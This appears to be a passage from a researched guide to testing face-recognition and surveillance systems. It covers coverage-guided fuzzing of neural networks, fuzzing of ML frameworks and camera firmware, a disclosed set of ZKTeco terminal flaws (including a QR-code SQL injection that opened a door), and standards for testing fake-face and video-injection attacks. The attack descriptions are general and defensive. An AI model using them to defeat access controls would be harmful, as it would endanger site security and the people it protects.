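| Adversarial changes | Clean | 26.35% | 27.16% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial | 63.50% | 67.19% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted | 35.93% | 36.38% |

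The coverage condition was ahead in only one of six rows, by less than half a percentage point. The gaps in the other rows are also small. For example, relative gains of 60.25% and 63.46% raise the adversarial score from 28.71% to about 46.0% and 46.9%, respectively.

The experiment doesn't show that coverage did harm. The average of 63.46% comes from two models, whose gains of 58.34% and 68.58% differ by about three times the gap in question. The comparison may also favour the models without coverage, which probably had more bugs to learn from because the coverage condition discards any bug that doesn't raise coverage. Still, the experiment gives a buyer no reason to prefer a detector whose developer selected its retraining images by coverage.

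Retraining seems to have helped considerably, although some of the gain may have come just from having more photographs. The retraining set included the original photograph for each bug as well as the changed copy, and none of the 20 models was retrained with only ordinary extra images for comparison.

Coverage was also a poor guide to how well the detector worked. At a threshold of 0.25, neuron coverage was 64.81% on the clean images and 63.66% on the corrupted ones, even though the detection score was about 42% lower on the latter. Coverage was highest, at 69.27%, on the adversarial images, where the detector also did badly. A buyer who sees a coverage percentage in a test report could easily mistake it for a measure of accuracy, which it was never meant to be.

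### Can coverage still guide a search?

Coverage might still help a fuzzer select which harmless mutants to keep and mutate again, even if the final figure means little. It might also show how varied a test set is.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) noted that earlier research had found little correlation between neuron coverage and the quality of a test set. They proposed a replacement, neural coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs in each layer spread and how they vary together. They described its ability to find prediction errors as promising.

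Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question whether NLC is a coverage measure. Adding tests should never lower coverage, but NLC uses variance, which can fall when tests are added. In their example, two images give one neuron outputs of +10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Two more images, with outputs of +5 and −5, bring the variance down to 62.5, although the larger test set is no worse and may be better. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the figure only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the figure by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

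Kim and colleagues nonetheless accept that NLC could help to guide a test generator or compare test sets if someone dealt with the falling values. They object more broadly to treating coverage as a measure of how well a test set reveals faults. A test set of only edge cases may find many errors but have low coverage because it leaves out ordinary cases. They also doubt that coverage is a good measure of variety. A person would call 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs repetitive, but the copies can produce quite varied activity inside a network.

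In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) designed a search to increase three of Ma and colleagues' coverage measures at once. The measures conflict because an image that pushes a neuron outside its usual range can't also cover a section inside that range. The search increased coverage by about 12% on a large network and about 40% on small ones, and some of the new images exposed errors. Higher coverage is expected from a search that rewards it, and doesn't show whether coverage guidance helps find more errors. To test that, a study would have to give a guided fuzzer and an unguided one the same computing time, then compare how many different, valid errors each found.

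### FuzzInsight

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven coverage measures, each with three ways of choosing seeds, on four collections of small images: handwritten digits, house numbers, German traffic signs, and everyday objects in 100 classes. Each of the 84 set-ups ran for up to 15,000 rounds.

Vekariya and colleagues first examined how much of the available data each fuzzer used. TensorFuzz's strategy, which prioritises recently added mutants, found errors from an average of only 6.99% of the original seeds. DeepHunter's, which prioritises seldom-used images, averaged 64.61%. Vekariya and colleagues' own strategy limits how often the fuzzer can mutate the descendants of any one original seed, normally to about 100 times. It averaged 77.58%, but on images of house numbers it barely beat DeepHunter's, at 48.82% against 48.10%.

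The coverage measures differed greatly in run time. The table lists the average over the four collections for the five measures with published averages or totals.

| Coverage measure | What it tracks | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | Distance from the centre of an image's class | 128 minutes |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | Estimated density of the training data | 148 minutes |
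| Mahalanobis surprise coverage | Distance adjusted for the spread of the class | 152 minutes |
| Neuron coverage | Each neuron, against one threshold | About 18.6 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | 1,500 sections for each neuron | About 52.5 hours |

The gap in running time was widest on the everyday objects, where k-multisection coverage took about six and a half days and class dispersion took 126 minutes. These times come from a desktop-class machine with an older graphics card, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute times.

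The more computationally demanding measures added little benefit. Vekariya and colleagues retrained each network on the errors found with one measure, then tested it on unseen errors found by fuzzing with the others. Average accuracy on these images rose from 2.82% to 80.36%, with only modest differences between measures. The starting figure is low because the fuzzer had selected images that the network got wrong. The choice of seeds mattered more. On the everyday objects, retraining with errors from TensorFuzz's strategy raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points, compared with about 84 for the new strategy. Retraining with the TensorFuzz errors also lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 42.77 points.

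All 84 set-ups used some form of coverage guidance, so the study has no unguided baseline. The similar results could mean that all seven measures help about equally, or that none of them helps and the results come entirely from the mutators and seeds. If so, even the fastest measure would be wasted effort. The study supports choosing a fast measure over a slow one, but it can't show that a fuzzer needs a coverage measure.

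The error counts also need care, because some mutated images may no longer match their original labels. The fuzzer recorded every misclassified mutant as an error, more than 1.5 million in all, and its mutators had no strict limit on how much they could change an image. In the generator studies described earlier, human judges often saw a different digit in house-number images after mutation.

Four collections of small images also cannot show much about surveillance. Each picture has one main subject and one correct label. A fence camera records large frames in which a person may fill only a few dozen pixels, stand behind someone else, or appear for three seconds. The detector has to find an unknown number of people, and an alarm depends on several consecutive frames. Vekariya and colleagues say they would have to develop new ways to compute their faster measures before extending them to tasks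 such as 3D object detection. Face matching differs from both labeling and detection because the system must compare people who never appeared in its training data.

### Covering the conditions on site

A tester can instead list the conditions in which the camera has to work and count how many of them the tests include. This requires no access to the network, and a site manager can understand the result. The perimeter camera might have this list:

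- light: day, dusk or night
- distance: near, middle or far
- angle: the person faces the camera, stands side-on or faces away
- crowding: one person, a few people or a crowd

There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 full combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. Here there are six pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of values, so there are 54 pairs to cover. One test covers six of them, and nine well-chosen tests cover all 54:

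| Test | Light | Distance | Angle | Crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Near | Facing | One |
| 2 | Day | Middle | Side-on | A few |
| 3 | Day | Far | Away | Crowd |
| 4 | Dusk | Near | Side-on | Crowd |
| 5 | Dusk | Middle | Away | One |
| 6 | Dusk | Far | Facing | A few |
| 7 | Night | Near | Away | A few |
| 8 | Night | Middle | Facing | Crowd |
| 9 | Night | Far | Side-on | One |

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with three values each have 59,049 combinations, but 15 tests can cover every pair of values.

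The nine tests will expose a fault that depends on any two conditions, such as night and distance, provided that it shows up reliably, but they can miss a fault that needs three. For example, no test in the table has a distant person facing away at night, which is how an intruder might look while leaving. Covering every combination of three values would take 27 tests. The nine tests cover all the pairs, a third of the combinations of three values, and 11% of the full combinations. A vendor could truthfully report any of these figures as its coverage, so a buyer needs to know which combinations the figure counts.

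If the tester adds six demographic groups to the list, there are 486 full combinations, and 18 tests can still cover every pair. But each group would appear in only three tests, under different conditions from the other groups, so a higher miss rate for one group might only reflect darker scenes. Running all nine tests for each group takes 54 tests and allows a fair comparison. For the turnstile, the tester would also need to compare strangers within each group, because the false match rate at a single threshold can differ between groups.

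Each row also needs many repetitions. If one volunteer walks past once and the detector finds her, the tester has shown that it can work in those conditions, but not how often it does. The list may be incomplete too. If nobody thought to include a spider's web over the lens, the tester can't tell from nine perfect results whether the detector would work with one there.

Some researchers have tried to automate the list of features to cover. Kim and colleagues describe a method called input domain coverage, in which a generative network learns the features that vary between images and the tester covers combinations of them. They report that this coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. But a learned feature may not correspond to anything a site manager would recognise, such as dusk or distance.

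### Covering types of attack

A red team can count attack types in much the same way. If its plan for the turnstile lists five attack species (classes of fake made in the same way) and the team tests four before time runs out, it has covered 80% of the list.

Testing four of five kinds of fake gives 80% coverage, but this is less reassuring than 80% coverage of weather conditions. If the camera was never tested in fog and the site has fog on five days a year, the gap matters only on those five days. An attacker who learns that nobody tested the fifth kind of fake can use it every time, and a high average over the other four offers no protection against it. The test report should therefore give the result for each kind of fake and name the one that the team left out.

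The coverage figure also doesn't reflect effort. Testing a species of fake adds 20 percentage points whether the team made one crude attempt or spent a month improving the fake. The report should therefore give the number of attempts, the skill of the people who made the fakes and the feedback they received from the system alongside the percentage. Combinations of fake and lighting also matter, because a fake that fails in good light may succeed at dusk, when the turnstile's camera captures less detail.

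## What does fuzzing find in the software around the model?

The face matcher and the person detector are a small part of the code in the turnstile and the fence camera. Ordinary programs around them decode images, answer network requests, look up employees and switch the lock. A flaw in any of these programs can defeat the system even if the model makes no mistakes. For example, if a stranger can add his photograph to the staff list, the matcher will correctly recognise him and open the gate.

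### The code between the lens and the lock

| Component | What it handles | What a flaw could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Image or video decoder | Camera frames, uploaded photographs | The model receives a garbled picture, or the program crashes and raises no alarm |
| Network services | Video streams, settings pages, remote commands | An outsider changes settings or takes over the device |
| Model-file loader | The network's stored parameters | A malicious file takes over the device before the network runs |
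| Machine-learning framework | The network's arithmetic | Scores are wrong, with no error message |
| Database | Names, templates, permissions | A stranger passes as an employee |
| Door-control interface | The unlock signal | The gate opens without any face comparison |

A machine-learning framework is a general library, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, for building and running neural networks. Fuzzing works best on the decoder, the loader and the network services, because they take in complicated data from outside and often crash when they mishandle it. It works less well on the database and the door interface, because their worst failures may look like normal operation.

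### How a fuzzer works through a decoder

The tester first writes a harness, a short program that passes each generated input to the code under test. The tester then builds that code with instrumentation, extra instructions that record which branches each input takes. Suppose the code is this invented image decoder:

```
read marker, width, height, data_length
if marker is wrong: reject
if width = 0 or height = 0: reject
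buffer = space for width × height bytes
copy data_length bytes from the file into buffer
```

The bug is in the last line. The decoder never checks that the data will fit in the buffer.

If the marker is four bytes long, a random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing the first check. A fuzzer that alters real images passes it at once. Instrumentation can help even without a real image if the decoder checks the marker one byte at a time. An input with the right first byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and moves on to the second byte. It would then need about 1,000 changes (4 × 256) on average, counting only changes to the byte being checked.

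The fuzzer also has to detect the overflow. A copy that runs three bytes past the buffer may do no visible damage in a test, but a longer one could let an attacker overwrite something important. Testers therefore add a sanitizer, a set of checks that stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't.

### Many crashes, few bugs

Yegorov, Kobrin and colleagues (2024), in *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks*, applied this method to the code that loads models and other files. Their toolset, Sydr-Fuzz, first trims the corpus (the fuzzer's starting inputs) so that the run starts faster. They stopped each run after an hour without new coverage or after 24 hours in total.

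Triage then sorts the crashes into distinct bugs. Sydr-Fuzz compares stack traces, the lists of functions that were active when the program crashed. It ignores functions from the fuzzer or standard libraries and treats crashes whose remaining traces are identical as the same bug.

| Code under test | Crashes | Distinct bugs |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's loader for saved models | 345 | 2 |
| h5py, which opens a file format used for saved models | 190 | 1 |
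| TensorFlow functions for images, audio, text and files | 0 | 0 |

All three bugs were in underlying libraries, so a vendor that fuzzed only its own code would have missed them. Yegorov and colleagues submitted fixes for all three. The tests found no bugs in TensorFlow, but this is weak evidence that its code is sound, because each test ran for at most a day on four processor cores. The same group had already found an error in TensorFlow's audio decoder by fuzzing its C++ code directly.

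The table is also a warning about crash counts in sales material. A vendor that had "eliminated 345 crashes" might have fixed two bugs.

### What code coverage leaves out

Code coverage is much more useful to a buyer than neuron coverage because it can reveal real gaps in the tests, such as a firmware-update function they never ran.

High coverage is much less informative about the code that the tests did run. One valid photograph and two files that the invented decoder rejects are enough to reach 100% coverage, but they can still miss the overflow, because it depends on how three numbers relate to each other.

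Some faults also depend on the order and timing of requests. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the software that runs large language models for many users at once. Their fuzzer generates timed sequences of requests instead of single inputs. It found 15 vulnerabilities. Developers confirmed ten, and two received CVE numbers, identifiers in a public catalogue of software flaws. Some of the vulnerabilities involved one request interfering with another. A server that analyses video from many cameras could have similar faults, and a harness that sends one frame at a time would probably miss them.

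Logic errors are even harder for a fuzzer to find. If a programmer forgets to check whether a badge has expired, the turnstile opens for a former employee and nothing crashes. To catch this, the tester has to write a separate oracle, such as a rule that the turnstile must never open for anyone without current permission.

### Turning a wrong answer into a crash

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) made an ordinary fuzzer look for wrong answers. One of their targets was OpenCV, a widely used open-source vision library. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV's face detector found a face, then added code to crash the program whenever the detector found none. They also hid genuine crashes from the fuzzer so that it would search only for missed faces.

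After 10.1 million mutations, the fuzzer produced a valid image file that Google Photos displayed as a clear face. OpenCV decoded the same file incorrectly, and its detector found nobody. The method worked in all five trials. A better detector would not have solved the problem, because the decoding error occurred before the image reached it.

Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs, one of them by reading code because their fuzzer could not handle Python. They disclosed five vulnerabilities to the maintainers. Three received CVE numbers, all for flaws that let an attacker crash a program or run code on the machine. The bugs that only corrupted a model's output received none, and maintainers marked many of them as not worth fixing. That is arguably the wrong priority for a fence camera, because a guard may notice when the video feed goes dead but not when the detector misses somebody on a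 live feed.

A simple filter would have stopped most of the crashes, since a second image library rejected all but seven of the 3,197 crash-causing images the researchers checked with it. The images that hid a face passed this check because they were correctly formed files. To catch such images, a tester could decode each file with two libraries and compare the resulting pictures. The OpenCV results are now old, but this test applies to any camera that decodes images before analysing them.

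### Silent errors in frameworks

Framework bugs can also corrupt results without a crash. In *GPU-Fuzz*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the basic operations of neural networks on a graphics processor. They wrote down the rules for each operation's valid settings, then used a solver to generate unusual settings that obeyed those rules. This exposed 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle. Seven involved improper memory access, and five of those caused no visible error unless a memory checker was running.

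The researchers also compared GPU-Fuzz with an older fuzzer, NNSmith, in five four-hour runs on PyTorch. NNSmith reported an average of 296 faults per run, mostly mismatched numbers. GPU-Fuzz reported 106, including 26 serious memory errors. GPU-Fuzz was better at finding the faults that an attacker might exploit, but a buyer who compared only the totals would have preferred NNSmith. The totals probably also include repeats of the same fault.

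How much these bugs matter depends on what an attacker can control. A fence camera usually runs one fixed network on frames of one fixed size, so an intruder in front of the lens cannot choose the odd settings that trigger most of these bugs, but someone who can replace the model file may be able to. Li and colleagues ran their tests on a data-centre processor, and a camera's chip may run quite different software that needs its own tests.

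### Fuzzing a camera without its source code

A buyer rarely has a camera's source code but may be able to obtain its firmware, the software installed on the device. *FuzzBox* (2025) runs firmware in an emulator, where the fuzzer can track which parts of the code each input reaches. It rediscovered three known vulnerabilities, including a buffer overflow in a network camera's web server, and reached more of the code than a fuzzer that altered recorded network traffic. The researchers directed it at the part of the web server that contained the known flaw, so the experiment shows that the method can work on a camera, but not how many unknown flaws it would find.

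Checking a device for known flaws is easier than looking for new ones, but much less informative. *IoTFuzzSentry* (2025) tried existing test inputs on two commercial cameras. Inputs written for flaws in another maker's cameras produced only the messages "bad request" or "probably not vulnerable". A clean result may mean only that the inputs did not suit the device.

### Twenty-four flaws in a face-recognition terminal

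The most detailed public case is a ZKTeco door terminal that accepts faces, passwords, electronic passes and QR codes. The security company Kaspersky (2024) announced 24 vulnerabilities in it and published the technical details on its research site, Securelist, in *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*. The last column below is an estimate of whether a fuzzer that looked only for crashes would have noticed each class of vulnerability.

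| Class of flaw | Number | What it could allow | Visible as a crash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 7 | Running an attacker's code | Usually |
| SQL injection (outside text alters a database query) | 6 | Posing as another user, reading stored data | Rarely |
| Command injection (outside text runs as a system command) | 5 | Full control of the terminal | Rarely |
| File write | 4 | Adding people, replacing programs | Rarely |
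| File read | 2 | Stealing photographs and password data | No |

On this estimate, a crash detector would have missed most of the 17 flaws in the last four rows. A fuzzer could find them if it had suitable oracles, which are rules for recognizing a failure. For example, testers could plant a marked file on the terminal and check whether any reply contains the marker. Without such rules, weeks of fuzzing could find nothing wrong with a terminal that anyone on the network could control.

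Kaspersky's researchers appear to have found the 24 flaws by hand. They scanned the terminal's network services, presented hand-made QR codes, copied the firmware from a memory chip and read the disassembled code. Securelist attributes none of the flaws to fuzzing. Many came from one error in a shared database library, so they are not 24 independent mistakes. Kaspersky grouped the flaws under six CVE numbers according to the patches they needed.

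One of the SQL injections bypassed the face matcher and opened the door. The terminal passed text from a QR code to its database without proper checks, so a crafted code made the database treat the visitor as a legitimate user. A presentation-attack test of the camera could therefore have given a perfect result without finding this flaw.

Another malformed code made the terminal restart, and the researchers first suspected a buffer overflow. The disassembled code showed that the terminal had rebooted by design because camera data had not arrived within two seconds. A black-box tester would have seen only the restart and might have reported the wrong cause.

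Every service on the terminal ran with the highest privileges, so an attacker could control the whole device through any one flaw that let them run code. Design weaknesses like this largely determine how much harm each bug can do, but fuzzing does not measure them.

### Which flaws has ZKTeco fixed?

Kaspersky reserved one of the CVE numbers in July 2023 and disclosed the flaws publicly in May and June 2024. When it made the June announcement, it did not know whether patches existed. Three days later, ZKTeco's *System Update Notification* (2024) promised firmware for "minor vulnerabilities", starting on 23 June. Owners had to download the firmware and install it on each terminal from a USB drive. On 24 June, ZKTeco (2024) announced that the reported issues were "thoroughly resolved".

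Neither notice included a CVE number, so an owner could not match the update to Kaspersky's list. MITRE's *CVE-2023-3939* (2024), the catalogue entry for the command injections, lists one firmware version as affected and the status of other versions as unknown. ZKTeco's claim may be true, but neither notice cited an independent retest.

Other companies sell the same hardware under their own names. NIST's *CVE-2023-3942* lists two Smartec models alongside ZKTeco's, "and possibly others". The owner of a rebranded terminal may never see ZKTeco's notices.

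A separate flaw in ZKTeco's BioTime software shows why the delay matters. According to NIST's *CVE-2023-38950*, ZKTeco fixed it in a version whose number suggests a build from June 2024. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

ZKTeco's more recent notices are more detailed, but not always clear. In April ZKTeco (2026) disclosed a flaw in other face-recognition firmware that could give an attacker full administrative control, but the bulletin lists the same version as both affected and fixed. In September ZKTeco (2026) reported unauthorised access and authentication flaws in its access-control software. These too are mostly failures that a crash detector would miss.

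### When a language model writes the tests

Writing harnesses and oracles has been slow, skilled work. Two of GPU-Fuzz's developers spent about a month extracting the rules for its operations. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model for much of this kind of work. Their tool, TransFuzz, takes an old bug report, looks for functions that do a similar job, and has the model write a test program and an oracle for each. The model then reviews the result to filter out false alarms.

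TransFuzz found 79 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, 12 of which received CVE numbers. In PyTorch, 31 of the 56 bugs were silent. About three-quarters of the silent bugs were over three years old. Comparing CPU and GPU results, a common form of differential testing, would have missed 96% of the silent bugs.

A language model can also look for bugs by reading source code, without running any tests. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used one to trace data through PyTorch's code and look for places where one part relies on a check that another part never makes. This turned up 31 new bugs, of which maintainers confirmed 26. The fuzzers in the comparison missed 30 of the 31, because a fuzzer has to reach the faulty code and also cause a visible failure. The comparison covers only bugs that the new method found, so it doesn't show how many bugs fuzzers would find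 that code reading would miss, and testers have good reason to use both.

For a vendor with source code, these results make it harder to justify testing only for crashes. A model could draft oracles for the door terminal's database and file functions, and an engineer could check them. The tester still has to confirm each reported bug, because a model-written oracle can be wrong.

Attackers can use the same methods. TransFuzz learned patterns from PyTorch's public bug reports and used them to find 23 crashes in the two other frameworks, so a published flaw in one product may help somebody find its equivalent in another. Both research teams worked on open-source frameworks with long public bug histories, whereas a door terminal has neither open source code nor such a history. But Kaspersky's researchers obtained the firmware from a terminal they had, and an attacker could buy one too. If models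 speed up the search for flaws in that firmware, an owner who takes months to update every door by USB drive will be exposed to more attackers in the meantime.

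## How are access systems tested against fake faces and false camera feeds?

An impostor can try to fool the face matcher without breaking into the terminal's software. He might show the turnstile's camera a fake of an employee's face (a presentation attack) or replace the camera's data with a video of the employee (an injection attack). He might also get a doctored photograph onto the staff file, so that the matcher compares him with the wrong picture. Laboratories have tested products against presentation attacks for years, but standard tests for injection attacks are much newer. Software for detecting doctored photographs still misses many of them.

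### A presentation-attack test, step by step

The usual basis for these tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, the part of the international standard on presentation attacks that covers testing and reporting. Printed photographs of employees are one attack species, and paper masks are another. The tester counts two kinds of error:

```
APCER = attacks of one species classed as genuine / all attacks of that species
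BPCER = genuine presentations classed as attacks / all genuine presentations
```

Both rates measure the liveness check, the software that decides whether a live person is in front of the camera. A fake that passes this check must still match the photograph on file, which a crude mask may fail to do. Tests of a complete system therefore often report the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks of one species in which the system accepts the attacker as the employee.

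The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in technology, sets out one such test in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). The laboratory enrols 15 volunteers and chooses 14 types of fake, called species. It makes one fake of each species for each volunteer, 210 in all. It then checks their quality, for example by confirming that a fake fools a different system with no liveness check. Otherwise a product could pass just because the fakes were poor likenesses. The tester presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per species and 2,100 in total.

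FIDO sorts the species by the effort they take:

| Level | Time to prepare | Skill | Examples for faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day | Layman | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone |
| B | Under seven days | Proficient | Paper mask, video with movement and blinking |
| C | Over seven days | Expert | Silicone or theatrical mask |

Six of the 14 species come from Level A and eight from Level B. The certification test includes none from Level C, so passing it is not evidence that the product would stop a silicone mask.

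Genuine users also try the system, ten times each, with changes in lighting, pose and expression. The vendor sets the match threshold in advance and must use the same one for genuine users and fakes. Testing both groups at one threshold shows whether the system stops fakes only by refusing genuine users as well.

If a camera doesn't react to a fake, FIDO counts the attack as failed, since some products respond to a suspected fake by doing nothing. If at least three fakes of one material get no reaction, the tester may skip the rest and record an IAPAR of 0%. A 0% result can therefore come from far fewer than 150 attempts, and only the full laboratory report gives the actual number.

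### Why an average is misleading

Suppose a laboratory tests the turnstile's liveness check with five species. The numbers are invented.

| Attack species | Attempts | Classed as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Photograph on a phone | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Video on a tablet | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Paper mask | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| Silicone mask | 150 | 57 | 38% |
| All five | 750 | 60 | 8% |

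An attacker who knows about the silicone mask will get past the liveness check on more than a third of attempts, so the 8% average does not reflect any attacker's chance of success. The average also depends on which types of fake the tester chooses. If the laboratory added three more kinds of printed photograph and the turnstile stopped them all, the average would fall to 5%, even though the turnstile would be no safer.

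Suppose the same test included 300 genuine presentations and the liveness check rejected six of them, a BPCER of 2%. At that rate, the check would stop employees about 40 times in a day with 2,000 passes. As with the match threshold, a stricter setting would stop more masks but also more employees, so an APCER is hard to interpret without the BPCER measured at the same setting.

### Who sets the pass mark?

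ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed, so a buyer cannot tell how well a product performed just from the fact that a laboratory tested it "in compliance with" the standard. In Biometric Update's *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, Kévin Carta, director of the French laboratory CLR Labs, points out that the standard also defines no evaluation levels and leaves key rules to each laboratory. He says the European specification for remote identity checks therefore relies on ISO/IEC 19989-3 instead, which rates the difficulty of each attack and links the attacks in a test to the level of assurance the buyer needs.

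Laboratories and certification schemes therefore set their own limits. *ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022* (2022), from the commercial laboratory iBeta, describes a Level 2 test of a liveness check that involved ten people, five types of fake, up to $300 of materials per type and 750 attempts. iBeta allowed 1% of attempts to succeed, or seven in total. If that limit applied to the total and all seven successes came from one type of fake with 150 attempts, the success rate for that type would be 4.7%.

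FIDO applies its limits to each species separately, and adds an overall limit for products that check a selfie against an identity document:

| FIDO programme | Limit for each species | Limit over all species |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in components, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | None |
| Sign-in components, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | None |
| Remote face verification, both levels | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

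These limits are policy choices, and FIDO has changed them. A 2018 draft allowed a success rate of up to 50% for the worst species if most of the others stayed below 20%. The 7% limit dates from 2020.

An attacker who fails can try again. FIDO requires remote face verification products to allow at most five transactions, and advises laboratories to turn that limit off during testing. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in five attempts about 30% of the time (1 − 0.93^5).

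Real attempts are not independent, because some fakes work nearly every time and others never do. Even a rate for each species can therefore hide how vulnerable some people are. Suppose one volunteer's mask succeeds on all ten attempts and the other 14 volunteers' masks never succeed. The rate is 10 in 150, or 6.7%, and the product passes, but an employee whose face is as easy to copy as that one volunteer's would have almost no protection from this kind of mask. A buyer should therefore ask for results by person as well as by species.

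The public results don't include either breakdown. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a single IAPAR for each product, such as 0.00% for iProov's Dynamic Liveness and 1.76% for a product tested by TÜV Informationstechnik. With the usual number of attempts, 1.76% is 37 successes in 2,100, and no whole number of successes in the 150 attempts for one species gives that rate. The published figure is therefore probably an average over all 14 species, and the rate for the most successful species could be from 2% to 6.7%. The laboratory has to report that rate to the vendor, but only the vendor may share the report, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for it.

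FIDO's rules are also changing in 2026. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* reports that version 5.0 requires more test subjects for Level 2 face verification and lowers the limits on false acceptances and false rejections, to align more closely with NIST's digital identity guidelines. The article mentions no change to the limits on presentation attacks. In early August, FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed version 4.1, the source of the figures above, as the active version. Buyers should check which version the laboratory used for a FIDO certificate.

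Neither FIDO programme is designed for turnstiles. One covers components of personal sign-in devices and the other covers identity checks by phone or computer. Biometric Update's *Five vendors clear iBeta PAD Level 2 as biometric security benchmark rises* lists a closer match, a face-recognition engine and camera system from Suprema, among five products that no attack defeated in iBeta's tests. The result applies only to the version, settings and conditions tested. Sunlight in a glass-fronted lobby, for example, could change how both employees and fakes appear on camera.

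A pass at a higher level doesn't guarantee a good result at a lower one. Biometric Update's *Aware passes Level 3 biometric liveness evaluation by BixeLab* reports the vendor's statement that detection improved as the attacks became more sophisticated, and that no attacks succeeded at Levels 2 and 3. This implies that at least one of the simple attacks at Level 1 succeeded. Printed photographs and silicone masks leave different traces in an image, so a liveness check can detect one well and the other poorly.

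### Testing with a false camera feed

Most current injection tests cover phones and web browsers because, as Carta notes, the user controls the camera in a remote identity check. The turnstile's camera belongs to the site and sits inside a housing, so an attacker would have to open the housing or reach the cable. But if the employer lets new staff enrol from home with a selfie, an attacker could inject a false video during enrolment and put the wrong face on file.

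The European specification CEN/TS 18099 describes how to test for injection. The laboratory combines attack methods (ways of getting false data into the system) with attack instruments (the images or videos it injects). One method is a virtual camera, a program that the device treats as real hardware. Instruments include replayed recordings, face swaps and animated 3D faces.

Each attack has a score based on factors such as the time and expertise it takes, and the laboratory has to try attacks up to a maximum score set by the level of the test. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, iBeta's David Yambay recalls the limits as about 39 for Level 2 and 49 for Level 3. A Level 2 test might use virtual cameras and emulated phones, while a Level 3 test includes attacks that alter a device's operating system. If new software makes a difficult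 attack easy, the attack's score falls and lower-level tests include it. Two Level 2 certificates issued a few years apart may therefore cover different attacks.

Biometric Update's *Persona earns High-level IAD certification under European biometric standard* illustrates the scale of a test at the highest level. CLR Cert, the certification arm of CLR Labs, used at least 15 types of instrument and three methods on an Android product. That makes at least 45 possible combinations, but the article gives no figure for how many the testers tried.

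The choice of attack instruments matters as much as their number. Panellists in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel* point out that an attacker can inject genuine footage of a person filmed without their knowledge. According to research by Persona and the University at Buffalo, injection attacks are more likely to show a real face than an AI-generated one. A deepfake detector can't catch an unaltered recording, and a test that injected only deepfakes would leave out what may be the more common attack.

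Testers also need to check the quality of their deepfakes. Stephanie Schuckers, who directs the Center for Identification Technology Research (CITeR), described two face-swapping apps that her laboratory had tried. One app's output matched the target person in every frame, while the other's looked convincing at a glance but matched in none. She also found that most fakes in existing benchmark collections did not match the person they were supposed to imitate. A fuzzer has much the same problem when its mutant no longer shows the original digit. The matcher would probably reject such a fake anyway, so the whole system could do well in a test even if its injection detector did not work.

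One defence is to make an unpredictable change to the scene and check that it appears in the video. FIDO gives the example of projecting colours onto the face in a random order. Schuckers described a similar method that displays random shapes on the user's screen and looks for their reflections in the eyes. An old recording won't contain the right shapes, and a deepfake has to add them in real time. Testers therefore need to try both simple replays and attacks that respond to the change, or the defence will look stronger than it is.

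FIDO's version 4.1 requires much less evidence on injection attacks than on presentation attacks. For remote face verification, the vendor documents its protections and the laboratory checks the documents, but nobody has to attempt an injection. A certificate under version 4.1 therefore doesn't show that anyone attacked the product's video feed. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories said in February, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud, evolved*, that FIDO had added injection requirements to its programme for sign-in components, but version 4.1 has them only for remote face verification.

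An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* says it is based on the European specification and is likely to keep a system of weighted attacks. iBeta expects publication in 2027, while Allgrove thought in February that the standard would need almost two more years to mature.

### What did BixeLab's tests find?

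BixeLab, an Australian testing laboratory, has evaluated several products in 2026. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* reports a Level 3 presentation-attack test of Verichains' TrueID software. The laboratory made 100 attacks using four types of fake and recorded 40 genuine presentations from eight people. If it divided the attacks evenly, each type had 25 attempts, so one success would have raised the attack success rate for that type by four percentage points. A FIDO test uses 150 attempts per type.

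More importantly, the conclusion is only that BixeLab tested TrueID in compliance with ISO/IEC 30107-3 at Level 3. The account doesn't include the APCER, the BPCER or the number of successful attacks, so a buyer can't tell whether TrueID stopped all 100.

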